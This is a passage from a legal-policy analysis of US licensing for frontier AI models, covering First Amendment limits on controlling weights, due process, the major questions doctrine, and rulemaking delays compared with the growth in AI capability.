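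### Algorithms and weights

The First Amendment matters less if the government is restricting something other than speech. Mark and Scher argue that it probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run a model, but not the model's weights. People write the algorithms in programming languages that others can read, and engineers discuss them like other technical ideas. Training produces the weights automatically, as a vast list of numbers that serve as instructions for a machine, and people do not debate the individual numbers.

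The argument draws on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. (Mark and Scher at one point misdescribe it as a tool for finding security flaws.) The State Department required a license to export encryption, and Bernstein said this kept him from publishing or teaching his own work. A district court ruled that the human-readable source code was speech, like mathematical or musical notation, and that the license was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals also sided with him, stressing that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas.

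Bernstein's case is weaker support for the distinction than Mark and Scher suggest. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and say that the panel refused to protect object code. But the panel was deciding a case about source code, and an article in Lawfare points out that the district court had called object code protected "language" too. The panel's opinion is also not binding, even on the courts below the Ninth Circuit, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Mark and Scher warn that the case is not binding, but they attribute this to the government withdrawing it before the Supreme Court could rule, which happened after the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn the opinion.

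Another problem with the distinction is that nobody reads the data in a music file either, yet a ban on distributing songs would plainly restrict expression. Weights produce text that people want to read, and Mark and Scher themselves think the First Amendment probably protects this text as the speech of the person using the model. Readers also have First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, although the foreigners who wrote it had no such rights. A user could argue that a ban on a model keeps her from reading what it would have produced.

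Courts have only begun to rule on how the First Amendment applies to AI. In 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss, on First Amendment grounds, a mother's suit over her son's suicide, and the judge refused. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite view from the judge's. Whether model weights are protected expression was still unsettled in April 2026, when Trevino and Nikolich devoted a paper, *Securing the Weights*, to the question.

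The government might win even if weights are speech, because courts have often allowed it to restrict what software does. In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, accepted that code could be expressive but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVD copy protection. Other judges have allowed a prosecution for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, and limits on distributing files for making untraceable guns. A control on weights is closer to these restrictions than a ban on research papers would be, since people download a model mainly to use it.

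### Why a license is easier to defend

Mark and Scher call a license for model release an "administrative prior restraint". The developer still needs permission in advance, but the law promises an answer under known rules instead of banning publication. Much of the precedent comes from cities and states that licensed films, parades and newspaper racks. From these cases they derive four safeguards:

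1. The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a license.
2. The agency decides promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to either issue a license within a short fixed period or go to court themselves. A rule that let a developer release a model after 30 days unless the regulator objected with reasons would fit this pattern fairly well. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill has a deadline and an appeal, but it scores applicants partly on their reputation, which is a vague standard. The 1946 Act would fit even less well, because it let the AEC revoke an industrial license at any time.

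How closely a court examines the license depends on whether the rule targets the content of a model's output. A requirement to store weights on an isolated network would be "content-neutral" because it applies whatever text the model produces. The government would only have to show that the rule was substantially related to an important interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important, so preventing an AI catastrophe should easily qualify. Mark and Scher go too far when they add that a content-neutral licensing system does not need the four safeguards. The 2002 Supreme Court decision they rely on, about permits for events in Chicago's parks, still required adequate standards and access to the courts.

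A requirement that a model refuse to explain how to make a pathogen would probably be a "content-based" restriction on speech. It would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher see safety tests as aimed at dangerous conduct, and contrast them with the refusal of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They admit that conduct is hard to separate from speech, because models act mostly by producing text. Safety training can also change a model's political slant or make it refuse harmless requests, so a safety test about bioweapons might indirectly suppress other speech.

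The argument for the government's interest relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An aid group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organizations that the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court allowed Congress to forbid this because even harmless help could free up resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that either organization was about to attack the United States. By analogy, the argument goes, a published model with dangerous capabilities would save terrorists work, and officials would not need to identify a particular plot.

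Mark and Scher leave out a limit to the analogy with *Holder*. The Court stressed that the law covered only help given to the terrorist groups or coordinated with them, and left people free to speak independently on any subject. A developer who posts weights for everyone is closer to an independent speaker. *Holder* therefore helps the government show that its interest is compelling, but it does not settle whether requiring a license for all open models is narrow enough. A license requirement limited to models that had failed a published test for biological or cyber weapons would have a much better chance of being upheld.

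Permits for hardware avoid most of these difficulties, since chips and data centers are not speech. Requiring a license for a large training run is probably also legally safer than requiring one for release, because the developer has nothing to publish yet. That favors a construction permit like the one in the 1954 Act.

Disclosure rules raise a separate free-speech problem. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a law requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. The Ninth Circuit is considering how strictly to review one such law, California's AB 2013, which covers training data. Its ruling could affect the FRONTIER Act's provisions on public reports. S. 2938 is less vulnerable to this kind of challenge because developers would give their information to the Energy Department and would not have to publish it.

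A company that already has a license also has a right to due process, or fair treatment, before the government takes it away. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault. An AI company could demand a hearing before losing its license. In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing later, as it does when it destroys spoiled food. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, and to let licenses expire unless the developer renews them. They also want regulators to record their reasons whenever they treat one company worse than its competitors. Such records are more important after the California ruling that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

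### Why Congress must be explicit

No agency could create this system under its existing powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The agency had relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction". The Court applied the major questions doctrine and found that Congress had not clearly authorized such a large change. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system for AI.

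The doctrine limits agencies that stretch old laws, so Congress can satisfy it by stating the agency's powers clearly in a new one. According to Mark and Scher, the statute need not list every measure, but if Congress wants the agency to block the release of open weights or classify private research, the text should make clear that it can. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Requiring it to refuse licenses to models that give substantial help in making a biological weapon would be much safer than telling it to "regulate AI in the public interest," which would risk being struck down.

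The details of a statute's wording became more important after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They now decide for themselves what it means, though they may still give weight to an agency's reading if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. If S. 2938 became law, a court would ultimately decide what its undefined term "participate" required. Under the ruling, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term within stated limits, and a frontier AI law could do this for its compute threshold.

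Congress should probably also write each power so that it can stand without the others. In *Constitutional Collision* (2026), the law firm MBHB expects a "gauntlet" of constitutional challenges if Congress puts all of the White House's March 2026 AI framework into one statute. Licensing rules that did not depend on a secrecy rule could survive if a court struck the secrecy rule down.

### How long a rule takes

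An agency with clear authority would still have to write rules, for example to define which models need a license. For a significant rule the process has several stages:

1. The agency drafts the rule.
2. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft for up to 90 days.
3. The agency publishes the proposal and takes public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
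4. The agency responds to the comments and writes the final version.
5. OIRA reviews the final version for up to another 90 days.

The two reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to 240 days, not counting time for drafting or answering comments. For a complex rule, the comment period can last 180 days, which brings the total to 360.

The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a second procedure whenever an agency wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions, as a licensing form might. Mark and Scher give the maximum time as 208 days: 60 for internal approval of a notice, 4 to publish it, 60 for comments, 60 to approve a second notice, 4 to publish that, and 20 to prepare and submit the request. But their list also includes a final 60-day review by the White House budget office, which brings the total to 268.

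AI can change a great deal in that time. METR reported in November 2026 that AI models' time horizon was doubling about every 110 days. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

| Procedure | Maximum days | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with 30 days of comment | 210 | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
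| Rule with 60 days of comment | 240 | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| Rule with 180 days of comment | 360 | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| Information request, to submission | 208 | 1.9 | 3.7 times |
| Information request, with final review | 268 | 2.4 | 5.4 times |

Suppose the best models can handle 20-hour tasks when an agency sends its draft to OIRA. If the trend continued, they would handle roughly 90-hour tasks by the end of a 240-day process. The agency might have chosen its tests, and perhaps its threshold, for much weaker systems. If it could not start the information request until the rule was final, the two procedures would take 508 days, long enough for the task length to double more than four and a half times.

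These figures are maximums, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to its time horizon. The delay also affects general rules more than decisions about individual companies. An agency can refuse a license or suspend a model without writing a new regulation if the statute gives it that power. Congress could also shorten the wait by putting the main duties in the statute, where they would bind developers from the first day.

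### Exemptions from the usual procedure

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing and research classification from OIRA review and from the requirement to take public comments. They kept these recommendations when they revised the paper in December 2025. They also call for an exception to the Paperwork Reduction Act. Congress could explicitly exempt them from OIRA review in the law, or set a deadline too short for the review to happen.

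Existing law lets an agency skip public comment on military and foreign affairs, or when it has "good cause", such as an emergency. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted a claim of good cause for a rule that let officials revoke the licenses of pilots who posed a security risk, although the government had issued the rule more than a year after the attacks of September 11. Agencies often use such exceptions. A 2012 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had issued about a third of rules without advance notice. But an agency that relies on good cause risks losing in court. A judge struck down the federal mask mandate for public transportation during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because the health agency had not justified skipping public comment.

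The objection to a general exemption is that these procedures protect people from arbitrary power. Public comments let a small developer point out that a rule would bankrupt it for no benefit, or scientists warn that a test does not measure what the agency thinks it does. Niskanen Center's *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* traces the requirement to clear information requests partly to complaints from small businesses in the 1930s and partly to the view that agencies acting without coordination would often be shortsighted or even captured by the interests they regulate. Mark and Scher acknowledge the purpose of such safeguards, but consider hurried AI development a far greater threat than hurried rules.

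They may be right about an agency that means well, but the events of 2026 give reason to doubt that every agency would. The Commerce Department shut off Fable with a letter that, according to Anthropic, did not explain the security concern, and the White House has kept its testing framework private. An agency free from outside comment and central review could do the same to any developer it disliked, and only the courts could stop it.

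The exemptions could also make a licensing law easier to challenge. Judges can strike down any rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. Without a public record of how it answered its critics, an agency would find it harder to defend its rules against that charge, or to prove that its licensing standards were clear and no broader than necessary, which the First Amendment may require.

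Congress could get most of the speed with fewer drawbacks by letting the agency issue a temporary rule immediately and take comments while it is in force. The rule could expire after six months unless the agency had answered the comments and justified keeping it. OIRA could have 15 days to object instead of 90. Developers could not then use the rulemaking process to delay a rule until it was out of date.
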